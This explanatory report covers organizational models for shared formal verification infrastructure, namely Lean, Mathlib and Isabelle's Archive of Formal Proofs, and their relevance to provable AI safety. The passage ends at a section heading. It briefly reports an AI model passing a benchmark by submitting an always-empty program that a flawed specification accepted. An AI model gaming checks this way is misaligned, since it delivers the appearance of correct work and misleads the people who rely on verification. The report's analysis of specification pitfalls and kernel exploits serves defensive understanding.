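# Organizational models for building large shared formal verification infrastructure for AI safety

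## Formal proofs, shared libraries and what provable safety asks of them

Formal verification means proving, with a computer's help, that a program does what an exact description requires. A proof covers all of the program's inputs, while testing covers only the ones tried. People or AI systems usually write the definitions and proofs in a proof assistant, a program that checks them step by step. The best-known proof assistants are Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq).

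Some AI safety researchers want to rely on such proofs to keep powerful AI systems within bounds. Their proposals would require tools, libraries and formal descriptions of the world on a scale that no single user has reason to pay for. People who verify software and mathematics have faced the same problem on a smaller scale for decades, and have tried volunteer libraries, foundations, companies, government programmes and, more recently, non-profit start-ups.

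### A sorting program and its proof

Insertion sort puts a list of numbers in ascending order the way many people arrange a hand of cards. The teaching text *Sort* verifies it in Rocq. In slightly simplified notation, where `x :: rest` means a list that starts with x, the whole program is:

```
insert i []          = [i]
insert i (x :: rest) = i :: x :: rest       when i ≤ x
                     = x :: insert i rest   otherwise

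sort []              = []
sort (x :: rest)     = insert x (sort rest)
```

Given [3, 1, 2], the program works from the back. It starts with [2], inserts 1 to get [1, 2], then inserts 3 to get [1, 2, 3].

A specification is a formal statement of what a system must do or must never do. For sorting it has two clauses, which must hold for every list l:

- sort l is in ascending order;
- sort l is a permutation of l, meaning that it contains the same numbers, each as often as before.

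"In ascending order" needs its own definition. In *Sort*, an empty or one-item list is in ascending order. A longer list is in ascending order if its first item is no larger than its second and the list after its first item is also in ascending order.

The proof is by induction. One first shows that using `insert` to add a number to an ordered list gives an ordered list. The empty list sorts to itself, which is ordered. If `sort` correctly orders `rest`, then for `x :: rest` it inserts `x` into an ordered list, so the result is also ordered. Every list is finite, so these steps cover all lists. A similar argument shows that `sort` neither drops nor adds numbers.

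A person may find the steps of a proof by hand, through automated search or with an AI model. The proof assistant turns them into one long expression in a very simple language. A small part of the proof assistant, called the kernel, then confirms that each step follows by the rules of the logic from definitions, axioms or earlier results. The kernel checks every proof, and users have to trust it. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to Lean's kernel, explains that keeping it small lets anyone who trusts it ignore bugs in the much larger software that searches for proofs. Outsiders can also write their own kernel and use it to recheck a proof.

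The kernel's check covers only the two clauses. *Sort* contains no proof about speed, for example, so a program too slow to be useful could meet the same specification.

### A correct proof of the wrong thing

Without the permutation clause, a program that always returns the empty list would satisfy the specification, because the empty list is in ascending order. The kernel would accept a proof of this, and the proof would be valid but worthless to anyone who wanted a list sorted.

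In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave AI models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. One task, taken from an earlier benchmark called CLEVER, should have required a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates. Its main clause in effect required that a number x be in the result exactly when x is in the input and occurs once in the result. An AI model submitted a program that always returns the empty list, and Lean accepted the proof. When the result is empty, both sides of that "exactly when" are false for every x, so the clause holds. Requiring separately that the result have the same members as the input and that each member occur once would have ruled out this program.

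People wrote CLEVER's reference specifications, and many of them appear to be faulty. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three AI agents on all 161 tasks and found arguably erroneous reference specifications in 80 of them. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. The agents had much less trouble with the proofs. By CLEVER's own measure, the best agent completed 59 tasks from start to finish, compared with one in the original 2025 evaluation, and the top success rate on tasks with sound premises was 96.2%. At least for small programs, the hard part is now specifying what to prove.

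Mathematicians run into this too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a plausible-looking version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. In Lean, zero is a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 refutes it.

No proof can show that a formal statement matches what somebody had in mind. *Sort* quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." But one can state a requirement in two ways and prove the two equivalent. *Sort* does this for ascending order, comparing neighbouring items in one version and all pairs in the other. This is better at catching slips than misunderstandings. Sosso and colleagues found 13 further CLEVER tasks whose English descriptions could reasonably be read in two ways,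 so two careful people could write specifications that don't match. They also point out that any two specifications that no program could meet are trivially equivalent. An expert still has to read the formal statement, which is a good reason to share the specifications and definitions that experts have already read.

The specification is one part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it appears to mean: the kernel, specification, hardware model and assumptions. An April 2026 test of lean-zip helps show what the trusted base includes. Lean-zip is a compression program with a proof that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. In the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger had an AI agent test it on generated inputs more than 105 million times. The agent found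 no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code on which every compiled Lean program depends. It also found a crash in the unproved part of lean-zip that reads archive headers. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that a proof about a program requires trust only in the kernel, but a claim about how the compiled program behaves also requires trust in the compiler.

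### Four layers of infrastructure

The sorting proof relies mostly on general material that already existed, including the proof assistant, definitions of lists and permutations, and theorems about them. Larger projects use much more existing material, which falls into four layers: the proof assistant, general libraries, verified components, and models with their specifications.

A proof assistant, including its kernel, needs continuing work. On 28 July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a bug that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of any statement, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). An independent checker, nanoda, did not have this bug but had a different one, and Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean now ships with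 five kernels, and its developers advise running several of them on any proof that might be malicious, including unreviewed AI output. A person must still check that the theorem's statement is the intended one.

General libraries hold the definitions and theorems that many projects need. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) puts Mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean, at 1.9 million lines, the Archive of Formal Proofs, which serves Isabelle, at 4.8 million, and the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, at 3.7 million. The definitions matter at least as much as the proofs. Xena mentions a recent attempt to state, but not prove, the Hodge conjecture in Lean. It depends on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because Mathlib does not yet contain the necessary concepts. Anyone who wants to know whether the statement is right has to read those lines or trust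 whoever wrote them. Once such definitions have been reviewed by experts and added to Mathlib, later users can skip that work.

Verified components are finished programs, such as compilers, cryptographic routines and parts of operating systems, that come with proofs so that others can build on them without proving everything again. They have taken a great deal of work to produce. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small privileged core of an operating system, unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, puts seL4's first correctness proofs at around 20 person-years of work. By 2014 the specifications and proof scripts came to 480,000 lines.

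Models describe what a proof has to assume, such as how a processor executes instructions, what a program in a certain language means, or how a machine responds to its controls. Specifications define what should hold within the model. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a pipeline that uses nearly all the layers. The pipeline translates cryptographic Rust code that is in real use into Lean with existing tools (Charon and Aeneas, or Hax). Two shared libraries, ArkLib and CompPoly, supply the mathematical definitions that the code has to match, and two AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph, work on the proofs. The translation in effect contains a model of Rust. If that model is wrong, the proof may be about a slightly different program from the one that runs.

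### Provable safety

Provable safety approaches would allow an AI system to act only with a checkable guarantee that it meets a safety specification. They have three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it. The safety specification states, also mathematically, which of those effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of some harm. It is limited by what the world model covers, just as the lean-zip proofs were limited to the code within their scope, but a world model has to cover people, machines and physical processes as well as software. A verifier can use existing proof assistants, libraries and components. World models and safety specifications belong to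 the layer where the least has been built, and critics doubt that anyone can write adequate ones for open-ended settings.

### Who pays for the upkeep

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for anyone else and its owner cannot easily exclude people who do not pay. Mathlib and most proof assistants are public goods because anyone can download them. If a company spent millions on better definitions in Mathlib, its competitors would benefit too, so each potential funder does better by waiting for another to pay. This problem is less severe for some products than for others. A firm can charge for a verified compiler, or for expert help with one, but it would probably struggle to sell a basic definition, such as that of a polynomial.

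Constant upkeep makes this worse. Baanen and colleagues describe how people continually generalise Mathlib's theorems, rename them, move them between files and adapt everything to new versions of Lean. Code that worked with one version of Mathlib may fail with the next, so outside projects must keep up, and one that falls too far behind may become unable to contribute its results back. Keeping proofs valid as code, libraries and the proof assistant change is called proof maintenance. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), which draws on interviews with 30 practitioners in industry and academia, lists it among the underexplored obstacles to wider use.

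Universities are badly placed to do this work, since academic credit goes to new results. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organization, argues that academic incentives discourage larger team projects that are unlikely to yield publishable findings, while the profit motive keeps companies from producing public goods. Convergent Research, a non-profit that launches focused research organizations, says much the same about start-ups, whose investors want marketable products. Both are advocating a new kind of institution, which is a reason for some caution about their claims, but an account from inside the field supports them. Hähnle (2023), in *Software as Research Infrastructure*, estimates that about €15 million of public money went into KeY, a verification tool for Java programs that he has helped develop since the late 1990s. More than 20 doctoral theses relied on it for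 their experiments. Until recently, no money was earmarked for sustaining it, and people did the maintenance either unpaid or hidden inside other projects. His university's supercomputer had cost about the same, but it had several staff and hundreds of thousands of euros a year for upkeep. In 2021 KeY won a German grant for software quality, which paid for two doctoral students for three years.

Several kinds of organization have tried to fill the gap. In a community library, volunteers add to a shared body of definitions and proofs, and maintainers with authority to accept changes keep it coherent. A foundation is a neutral legal body that holds a project's name and funds and collects fees or gifts for its upkeep. In a government programme, a public agency pays teams at existing organizations to work on separate parts of a larger goal for a fixed period. A focused research organization (FRO)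 is a non-profit start-up with full-time staff, one technical goal and a limited term, usually about five years. Projects often combine these forms, and may move from one to another.

Four questions make it possible to compare them. The first is how much money or how many person-years the work took. Line counts are a poor substitute, especially now that AI systems write proofs. According to Xena, the code that Anthropic generated to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, nearly seven times the size Baanen and colleagues give for all of Mathlib. The second is who maintains the result, and whether anybody pays them for it. The third is why people contribute, since a salary, a publication, a tool they need for their own work and enjoyment attract different people to different tasks, and dull tasks may attract nobody. The fourth is how the artefact passes from those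 who built or first funded it to those who keep it going. Issues in Science and Technology's *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* urges FROs to plan this handover from the start and to choose a permanent foundation, state support, a company or something in between. Most of the older projects had no such plan when their first money ran out.

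## Mathlib: a volunteer library that acquired paid staff

Mathlib began in 2017, when the mathematical part of Lean's own library split off as a separate project. It had no initial funder, and no legal body carried its name until 2025. Contributors wrote the library and reviewed each other's work in their spare time or as a sideline to other work.

Mathlib grew from 140,000 lines in 2020 to about 2 million in October 2025, according to a seminar talk on the work of Baanen and colleagues. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) counted 2.36 million lines in a recent version, and about 254,000 definitions, theorems and similar items, excluding items that Lean generates automatically.

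Mathlib has grown steadily, with no sign of acceleration. It had around a million lines in mid-2023, so it gained roughly a million in the 27 months to October 2025 and about 350,000 in the 13 months after that. These figures are approximate, but AI systems were producing millions of lines of Lean code in the second period, and hardly any of that surge shows up in Mathlib. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) attributes the linear growth to strict human review. Ilin runs an archive that AI agents maintain, so he has a rival model to promote, but the people paid to support Mathlib also name the review queue as the main constraint.

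### From pull request to merge

Suppose a newcomer wants to add a small fact about semigroups, which are sets with an associative multiplication. The fact is that ((wx)y)z equals w(x(yz)). The Lean community's *Pull Request Review Guide* has a badly laid-out version of this theorem as a teaching example. Tidied up and with different names, it reads:

```
theorem regroup_four {S : Type*} [Semigroup S] (w x y z : S) :
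    w * x * y * z = w * (x * (y * z)) := by
  rw [mul_assoc, mul_assoc]
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces four elements of an arbitrary semigroup S. The second line is the statement, in which Lean parses `w * x * y * z` as `((w * x) * y) * z`. The last line is the proof, which applies the existing theorem `mul_assoc` once to get `(w * x) * (y * z)` and again to get the right-hand side.

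According to the Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* and Baanen and colleagues, the theorem would then go through these steps:

1. The newcomer discusses the idea on Zulip, the community's chat site, adds the theorem to a personal copy of the library and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change waiting for review.
2. Servers rebuild Mathlib with the change included. The check fails if anything in the library stops compiling or if a proof contains `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Programs called linters look for common faults in style and design, and a script posts a summary of renamed theorems and changed imports.
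3. If the checks pass, the pull request appears on a public review queue. Anybody may review it. In the guide's untidy version, a reviewer would notice missing spaces around the multiplication signs and a line that starts with a colon. The recommended reply is a pointer to the style guide, since the author is probably new. A reviewer would also consider whether the theorem is in the right file and fits the design of the code around it.
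4. The reviewer adds the label "awaiting-author". The newcomer makes the changes and removes the label, which starts another round of review.
5. A member of the official reviewer group, which consists of people with a record of useful reviews, can recommend the pull request to the maintainers. About one in three merged pull requests goes through this step.
6. A maintainer approves the change, or lets the author make the last corrections and trigger the merge. A bot called bors then builds the library again and adds the change to the main version only if the build succeeds.

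Only maintainers can accept changes. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) counts 28 of them in August 2026, plus 32 other reviewers, for a library with 770 contributors. A year earlier, Baanen and colleagues put the number of maintainers at around 30 and growing steadily, so the growth seems to have stopped. *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) found 33,444 closed pull requests in Mathlib's current repository as of April 2026, about 1,200 for each present maintainer.

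### What the reviewers add

The kernel would accept the untidy version of the theorem as readily as the tidy one. It would also accept a second definition of something Mathlib already has, and without review such duplicates cause trouble in an integrated library.

Mathlib, for example, defines modules and treats vector spaces as the special case in which the scalars form a field, such as the real numbers, so it has no separate definition of a vector space. If a contributor added one, it could be correct, but none of Mathlib's theorems about modules would apply to it until somebody proved that the two notions match. Everyone who later wrote about vector spaces would also have to choose a version. Rothgang's case for a single library is that any part of mathematics may turn out to be useful in combination with any other, so the parts have to be compatible. Reviewers enforce this compatibility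 when they review each pull request.

Mathlib's parts depend heavily on one another. According to *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026), the library had 8.4 million dependency links among about 308,000 declarations in February 2026, including automatically generated ones. That is an average of 27 links per declaration, so an awkward foundational definition can cause problems in many places.

Writing code that others can reuse seems to take deliberate extra work, even for experienced people. Asher and Pellegrino counted the intermediate facts proved inside a longer proof, where no other proof can refer to them. Mathlib has 0.21 of these per theorem, while the one-off proofs that the same community writes, reviews and keeps outside the main library have 0.89. The difference in subjects may explain some of the gap, but the most likely explanation is that people break proofs into reusable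 pieces when they are building a library but not when they want a single result.

Reviewers also check that statements express what was intended, which the kernel cannot do, and Rothgang puts expert-audited definitions and statements first among Mathlib's values. Baanen and colleagues add that newcomers learn through review. Newcomers can propose changes without fear of breaking something, because the computer catches broken proofs and an experienced user reviews everything else.

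This system works only for subjects that the reviewers understand. The Lean community advises contributors to consider whether mathematics departments normally teach or study their material and whether it falls within the maintainers' interests. If it does not, the maintainers may be unable to keep the code working as Lean changes. Combinatorial game theory has its own repository for this reason, and so do physics (PhysLib, 207,000 lines) and computer science (CSLib, 49,000 lines). A world model of a chemical plant or a power grid would almost certainly have to be kept outside Mathlib too. Mathlib could supply the calculus and probability theory it relies on, but Mathlib's maintainers would not review the model.

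### Keeping the library in working order

Whoever makes a change that breaks another part of Mathlib has to fix that part before the change can merge. Outside projects have to do their own repairs, which Mathlib's deprecation system is meant to make easier. When somebody renames a theorem, the old name keeps working for several months and produces a warning that gives the new one. A renamed file leaves a stub under its old name, because Lean looks for imported files before it issues warnings.

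The system helps with renaming, which is the most common kind of change, but upgrades still break many projects. Ilin's archive collects independent projects that depend on Mathlib, and he recorded how many failed to compile at each upgrade of Lean and Mathlib. In the move from Lean 4.30 to 4.31, 44 of 59 projects failed. In the next two moves, 58 of 91 and then 100 of 143 failed. Some smaller updates broke far fewer, including one that broke only 3 of 148. Still, anyone who builds a safety case on Mathlib should expect regular repair work for as long as the proofs need to stay current.

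Linters prevent some of the breakage. In 2025 Mathlib had 26 linters of its own that check code as people write it, plus 10 from the packages it depends on. Another 17 check the finished library. One linter warns people who follow a "flexible" proof command with a rigid one. Flexible commands include `simp`, which simplifies a statement using suitable theorems from the library. If somebody adds a theorem that `simp` can use, the simplified result may change, and a later command that depends on the old result will then fail. A prototype linter addresses subtraction of natural numbers, which stops at zero in Lean, so 3 − 5 = 0. A person who forgets this can state something different from what they intended.

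Keeping Mathlib fast also takes continuous work. When a theorem applies only to commutative groups, for example, Lean searches a register to check whether the object is one. Mathlib used to have a combined category for each pairing of an algebraic structure with a kind of ordering, such as ordered monoids or linearly ordered groups. With m structures and n kinds of ordering, this meant up to m × n categories, and Lean searched through them even when the question was purely algebraic. Yuyang Zhao split them up, so an author now states the algebraic structure, the ordering and their compatibility as separate assumptions. This takes more typing, but the number of categories no longer multiplies. Time spent on these searches fell by 20%, and Mathlib compiled 6% faster. Anne Baanen made a similar change to how Mathlib handles structure-preserving functions, which cut the computing work of a full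 build by 19%.

Redesigns like these are a good argument for keeping everything in one place. They change basic definitions that much of the library uses, and one group of maintainers could approve them. If the same material had been split into a hundred packages, each with its own owner, every owner would have had to agree and then update their own code.

A weekly script counts known shortcuts and workarounds and posts the totals to Zulip. Baanen and colleagues admit that this draws attention to the problems the script can count, so the community also keeps a list of problems that are harder to measure, such as unwritten policies and a directory structure that no longer makes sense.

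### Moving to Lean 4

The hardest maintenance job so far was the move from Lean 3 to Lean 4 between 2021 and 2023. Lean 4 is in practice a different language and cannot run Lean 3 code, so Mathlib's contributors had to either translate the whole library or stay with a proof assistant its developers were abandoning.

Preparing to port Mathlib to Lean 4 took more than a year. Mario Carneiro wrote mathport, a program that produced a best-effort translation of Lean 3 code, and a small group rebuilt the common proof commands in Lean 4. The work opened to the whole community in October and November 2022. Volunteers took files one by one, corrected the automatic translation and got the proofs to compile again. In ten months they ported on the order of a million lines, at about a dozen files a day.

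They managed this partly by putting off problems. Where the porters couldn't translate something faithfully, they used a workaround and left a "porting note" describing the problem. By the summer of 2023 the port was complete and the library contained well over 5,000 porting notes, roughly one for every 200 lines. Pietro Monticone classified them in early 2024. In the first quarter of 2025, Anne Baanen, Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin dealt with more than two thirds of them. By then, new features in Lean 4 had made many of the notes obsolete. About 1,500 remained when Baanen and colleagues wrote their paper later that year.

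Volunteers can evidently coordinate a very large effort when the goal is clear, the work divides into small pieces and the computer confirms when each piece is finished. They seem to have ported files without needing to be paid. The clean-up, however, waited well over a year and then fell largely to three people. At least some of it probably happened on paid time, since Baanen and Commelin both list the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, as an affiliation in the 2025 paper.

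### Why people contribute, and what runs short

Mathlib's contributors are volunteers only in a loose sense, since many have jobs close to the subject. The Lean community's *Mathlib maintainers* lists a reader in mathematics at Warwick, an engineer on Google DeepMind's AlphaProof team and a doctoral student at Cambridge. For most of them, Mathlib is not the main work their employer wants.

Rothgang says people formalize mathematics mostly because it's fun, like a video game or programming. He also mentions certainty about results, collaboration across fields and the wish to create a common good. Collaboration works unusually well because strangers can rely on each other's proofs without checking them. A project to formalize Carleson's theorem, a notoriously difficult result about Fourier series, had 28 contributors, many of them undergraduates or specialists in other fields. They wrote 35,000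 to 40,000 lines, including a lot of basic analysis that would suit Mathlib.

Projects like this also have a practical reason to contribute material back to Mathlib. While their code is in a separate repository, they have to repair it after every upgrade. Once it is in Mathlib, anyone who breaks it has to fix it, so contributors go through review once and then have little or no maintenance to do. The community has labels for pull requests from seven such projects, including Carleson and the human-led formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem.

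This incentive is weaker for AI developers. Xie and colleagues complain that these developers have relied on Mathlib for their recent successes in Lean without systematically contributing to it. A company that wants to show its system proving a famous theorem can work from a single version of Mathlib, publish the result and move on.

Mathlib's scarcest resource is experienced people's time. Most maintainers have teaching, administration or supervision to do, according to Baanen and colleagues, and everything that enters Mathlib has to pass through them. Reviewing also does less for a CV than formalizing a theorem, which can lead to a paper. The community holds regular group code reviews, partly to make the work more enjoyable and partly to train new reviewers.

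Meanwhile, the backlog of open pull requests grew. *Mathlib review and triage dashboard* (2024) shows 1,065 in September 2024. Baanen and colleagues reported about 1,500 in 2025, and by September of that year the Lean community put the figure at just under 2,000. Many of these were unfinished, blocked by other changes or waiting for their authors. About 300 were waiting for a reviewer, with a median wait of around two weeks. That is quick compared with a mathematics journal, but a pull request often needs several rounds of review, and other work may depend on it.

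### The Mathlib Initiative

In July 2025 Alex Gerko, founder and chief executive of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $10 million to the Lean ecosystem. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*, the Lean FRO received $5 million to make Lean easier to use, and Mathlib received $5 million to broaden and deepen its coverage. If an employee costs $200,000 a year with overheads, which is only a guess, Mathlib's share would pay for 25 person-years.

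Mathlib had no legal body that could employ anyone, so the money went to a new Mathlib Initiative inside Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that runs programmes for donors. In the public thread *Mathlib initiative announcement discussion* (Massot, 2025), the mathematician Oliver Nash explained that the Initiative is legally one of these programmes and can either remain one indefinitely or become an independent non-profit. In practice, he said, it is a group of people whose job is to support Mathlib and its maintainers. Patrick Massot wrote that they needed a host to handle payroll, hiring and legal questions because "nobody here is competent to do that or even willing to learn."

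The maintainers kept control of Mathlib when the funding arrived. Commelin said at the outset that they would still decide what enters the library, even though the Initiative's staff would work on the queue. A separate admin team handles procedural questions. According to the Lean community's *Admin team*, the members of all the community's teams elect it every year, with one equal vote each. The Initiative keeps a public task list where anyone can make requests, and it promises to consider each one.

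Chris Hughes, a contributor, worried that people would assume the Initiative ran the library, because it would be the only legal entity with Mathlib in its name. This concern is reasonable, especially about future donors, who will naturally talk to the organization that has a bank account. At least one maintainer, Bryan Gin-ge Chen, is also a senior engineer at the Initiative. The separation seems to hold so far. In August 2026 Rothgang, who belongs to the Initiative, still described the maintainers as the technical leadership.

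The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap* covers October 2025 to September 2026. Its main promise was that by the end of that period, 90% of review rounds would get a response in under a week. Response time is measured from when an author submits a pull request or removes the "awaiting-author" label until a reviewer next responds. The Initiative planned to hire an editorial team of research mathematicians with Mathlib experience, who would sort incoming pull requests, give them a first review and pass them to the right experts. Better software would close abandoned pull requests and help with assignment.

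This target was ambitious, because about half of the waits were longer than two weeks at the start and it allowed only a tenth to exceed one week. It also measures only how quickly reviewers respond, so a pull request that needs four rounds of review could meet the target every time and still spend nearly four weeks waiting for reviewers, on top of the author's own time. A team under pressure could improve the figure by sending quick, shallow replies, but the Initiative also promised quarterly reports on the size of the queue, which would probably expose that.

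It is unclear whether the Initiative met the target. In June 2026 the Lean community's guide still told authors to expect a review "within a few weeks" and warned that times depended on volunteers' availability. This is weak evidence, because guides go out of date. Two months later Rothgang was still appealing for reviewers, arguing that Mathlib can only grow if their number grows, and announced a training camp for January 2027. The Initiative's staff may well have shortened the wait, but reviewing still depends on unpaid experts.

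The *Roadmap* also addresses a problem for people who build on Mathlib. If verified libraries for probability and control theory require different versions of Mathlib, a team cannot use both in one project. The Initiative planned shared rules and tools to help projects upgrade together. This would matter a good deal for provable safety, where a single guarantee may need results from several specialised libraries.

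There is no public sign yet of what funding will follow Gerko's gift. The Initiative could seek new donors, but reviewing and upkeep are harder to pitch than a new theorem. If the money ran out, reviews would probably slow down first, but the library would still have its maintainers, rules and elected admin team, which existed before the Initiative and never depended on it.

### Pull requests written by AI

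AI has made Lean code much easier to write, but the same few dozen people still have to review it. AI's effect on the queue of open pull requests is hard to measure. thequantummilkman, in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, blames AI coding tools for part of the queue's growth but admits finding no statistics, only maintainers' reports of more spam. The queue was a problem before complaints about AI became prominent. Baanen and colleagues discussed it at length in 2025 without mentioning AI-written contributions.

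Maintainers clearly regard these AI-generated contributions as a burden. Rothgang describes people who submit AI-generated code they don't understand and then use an AI model to answer the reviewer's comments. They may mean well, but the reviewer ends up doing all the thinking, and he warns that this could burn reviewers out. In March 2026, the Lean community judged that AI-written code fell short of Mathlib's standard "by a large margin". It told people who were unwilling to learn Lean that a pull request from them would take more of the maintainers' effort than it was worth.

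Xie and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, letting AI do the reviewing too, on past pull requests. They collected 15,895 versions of proposed changes, all of which compiled. They counted a version as ready if Mathlib accepted it, and as not ready if its author later revised it or Mathlib never accepted it. They showed AI systems the code without the reviewers' comments. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, judged 500 versions of each kind. With the most background information, it recognised 92% of the ready versions but only 12% of the others, because it approved nearly everything. Its average over the two groups was 52%, where guessing would give 50%.

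Some of the "not ready" versions presumably needed only a small correction, so the test is harsh. Models released since then may also do better. But a reviewer that approves almost everything doesn't help a maintainer whose main job is to notice what needs changing.

For now, community rules require contributors to disclose any use of AI and to be able to vouch for all the code they submit. The rules also forbid using AI to write comments on GitHub or Zulip. Pull requests with a lot of AI-generated code get their own label, and further changes were under discussion in August 2026. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative are also incubating Tau Ceti, a separate library in which AI systems write all the code. Rothgang wants Mathlib to remain curated by people, and recommends Tau Ceti to anyone who just wants a large open library of formal mathematics.

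## The Archive of Formal Proofs and Mizar: libraries run like journals

The Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP), founded by Tobias Nipkow and Gerwin Klein in 2004, is the main shared library for Isabelle. Its editors review submissions much more lightly than Mathlib's maintainers do, because each submission becomes a separate entry under its authors' names and does not have to fit a common design. In 2025 the AFP held 929 entries by 566 authors, with about 300,000 lemmas in 5.3 million lines, according to the talk *The Archive of Formal Proofs* by Eberl, one of the editors. About half of the entries analyse or verify particular algorithms, as Baanen and colleagues point out, so the AFP is less purely mathematical than Mathlib.

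The AFP builds on a more tightly controlled library of about 900,000 lines that comes with Isabelle. Only about 15 active maintainers can change this core library. For example, basic complex analysis is in the core library, while the Riemann zeta function is in the AFP.

### How a proof becomes an entry

The Archive of Formal Proofs' *Entry Submission* requires each entry to run on the current release of Isabelle, produce a readable PDF, include an abstract and cite the books or papers it follows. Like a Mathlib pull request, an entry may not contain `sorry`. A server builds each submission in isolation, and a linter checks its style.

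One of the editors then claims the submission and nearly always reviews it personally, which takes between a few days and several weeks. The editor checks that the work is not trivial, has a clear structure and formalizes what its authors say it does. Eberl admits that the editors lack the time and expertise to guarantee that the formalization matches the authors' description. The AFP's website describes it as organized like a scientific journal, but Eberl compares it to a data repository such as Zenodo, except that the editors promise to keep every entry working.

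Authors get a publication in return. The Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP) has a journal's serial number and a preferred citation style, and dblp, the main bibliography of computer science, indexes it. One aim stated on its *About* page is to give authors "a central, citable place" for their work. This credit is often an extra, though. When the AFP had just over 100 entries, the vast majority accompanied a separate publication.

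Updating entries also complicates citing them. The editors once tried to give entries DOIs, the permanent identifiers that journals use. DOIs usually cost money and are meant for documents that never change, while AFP entries change all the time. Giving each entry a separate DOI in each release would have meant registering hundreds at a time. The editors gave up and try to keep the web addresses stable instead.

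### Who does the repairs

Officially, authors must agree to maintain their entries or name someone who will, and the Isabelle team only assists. In practice, Isabelle's developers make most of the updates when a change to Isabelle breaks an entry, according to *Reliably Reproducing Machine-Checked Proofs with the Coq Platform* (2022). Eberl gives the working rule as "if you break it, you have to fix it", usually within a week or two, and considers it unrealistic to expect authors to keep up with Isabelle indefinitely.

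Servers rebuild Isabelle and most of the AFP after every change to either. *Isabelle as Systems Platform* (Huch, 2024) explains that when an entry fails, the system e-mails the entry's maintainers. Developers can also test a change before they publish it. A new version of Isabelle comes out about every nine months, and the editors freeze a matching version of the AFP. Older versions stay available, so a reader can still find an entry as it was when somebody cited it.

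Free upkeep is probably at least as good a reason to submit to the AFP as the citation. According to Eberl, Isabelle projects outside the AFP soon stop working unless a company or large research group maintains them, as the seL4 team does with its proofs. Jeremy Avigad's formalization of the Prime Number Theorem had no such support and fell out of use.

The work of repairing proofs falls on people who did not write them and may not know the subject. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019) calls this a burden on Isabelle's developers and says that structured proofs and Sledgehammer help. Structured proofs state each intermediate claim, which limits how much of a proof a change can break. Sledgehammer passes a goal to external automated provers and can often find a replacement for a step in an unfamiliar proof.

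### How much breaks

In the mailing-list post *AFP statistics*, Tobias Nipkow (2017) roughly estimated that half the lines of an entry change over time. Makarius Wenzel, Isabelle's main engineer, replied that many of these changes were trivial, such as replacing an old keyword with a new one.

In *Why the Proof Fails in Different Versions of Theorem Provers*, Luan, Sanan and colleagues measured breakage by running old AFP proofs, without repairs, on newer Isabelle releases. When a step failed, their program skipped that goal and continued, so that one error would not hide the next. They found 12,079 breakages. About 7,000 came from moving to the next release, and the rest from tests that skipped one or two releases.

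| Upgrade of Isabelle | Lines tested | Breakages | Lines per breakage | Proof errors Sledgehammer could fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 to 2021-1 | 3.2 million | 3,007 | 1,070 | 5% |
| 2021-1 to 2022 | 3.6 million | 2,116 | 1,700 | 20% |
| 2022 to 2023 | 3.9 million | 1,886 | 2,090 | 54% |

Half of the breakages were references to a fact that no longer existed under that name, and the most common cause was renaming or moving things. Other failures are much harder to trace. As with `simp` in Lean, a new simplification rule can break an old proof. In one release, the developers added a few obvious facts about the maximum of two numbers to these rules, which sent the automatic command `auto` in an AFP proof down a search path it could not back out of. Replacing `auto` with another automatic command, `blast`, fixed the proof, but any of thousands of rules could have caused the failure.

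About 36% of the fixes that Luan and colleagues analysed were simple refactoring, such as using a new name, while 21% required new definitions and proofs. If the average repair took 20 minutes, which is only a guess, the 2023 upgrade needed about 630 hours, or roughly a third of a person-year. That seems modest for almost four million lines. The effort per line may keep falling, since Sledgehammer's success rate has risen, although Luan and colleagues caution that the later errors may simply have been of a different kind.

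The estimate leaves out the improvements that nobody makes because they would break too much. Wenzel (2019), in *Isabelle technology for the Archive of Formal Proofs with application to MMT*, calls the maintenance model conservative because developers must carry every change through all the entries. Huch and Wenzel (2024), in *Distributed Parallel Build for the Isabelle Archive of Formal Proofs*, write that a first attempt often fails and needs several rounds of refinement. Each round requires a rebuild, which by 2024 took four to eight hours on one powerful server. (One three-line command takes about 50 hours of processor time.) As a result, known problems in Isabelle's libraries often stayed open for a long time. Huch and Wenzel spread the work over several machines and cut the time to 36 minutes, or two hours with the slowest entries. This brought most of the AFP back under 45 minutes,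 the longest wait that maintainers consider reasonable.

### Who pays for the Archive

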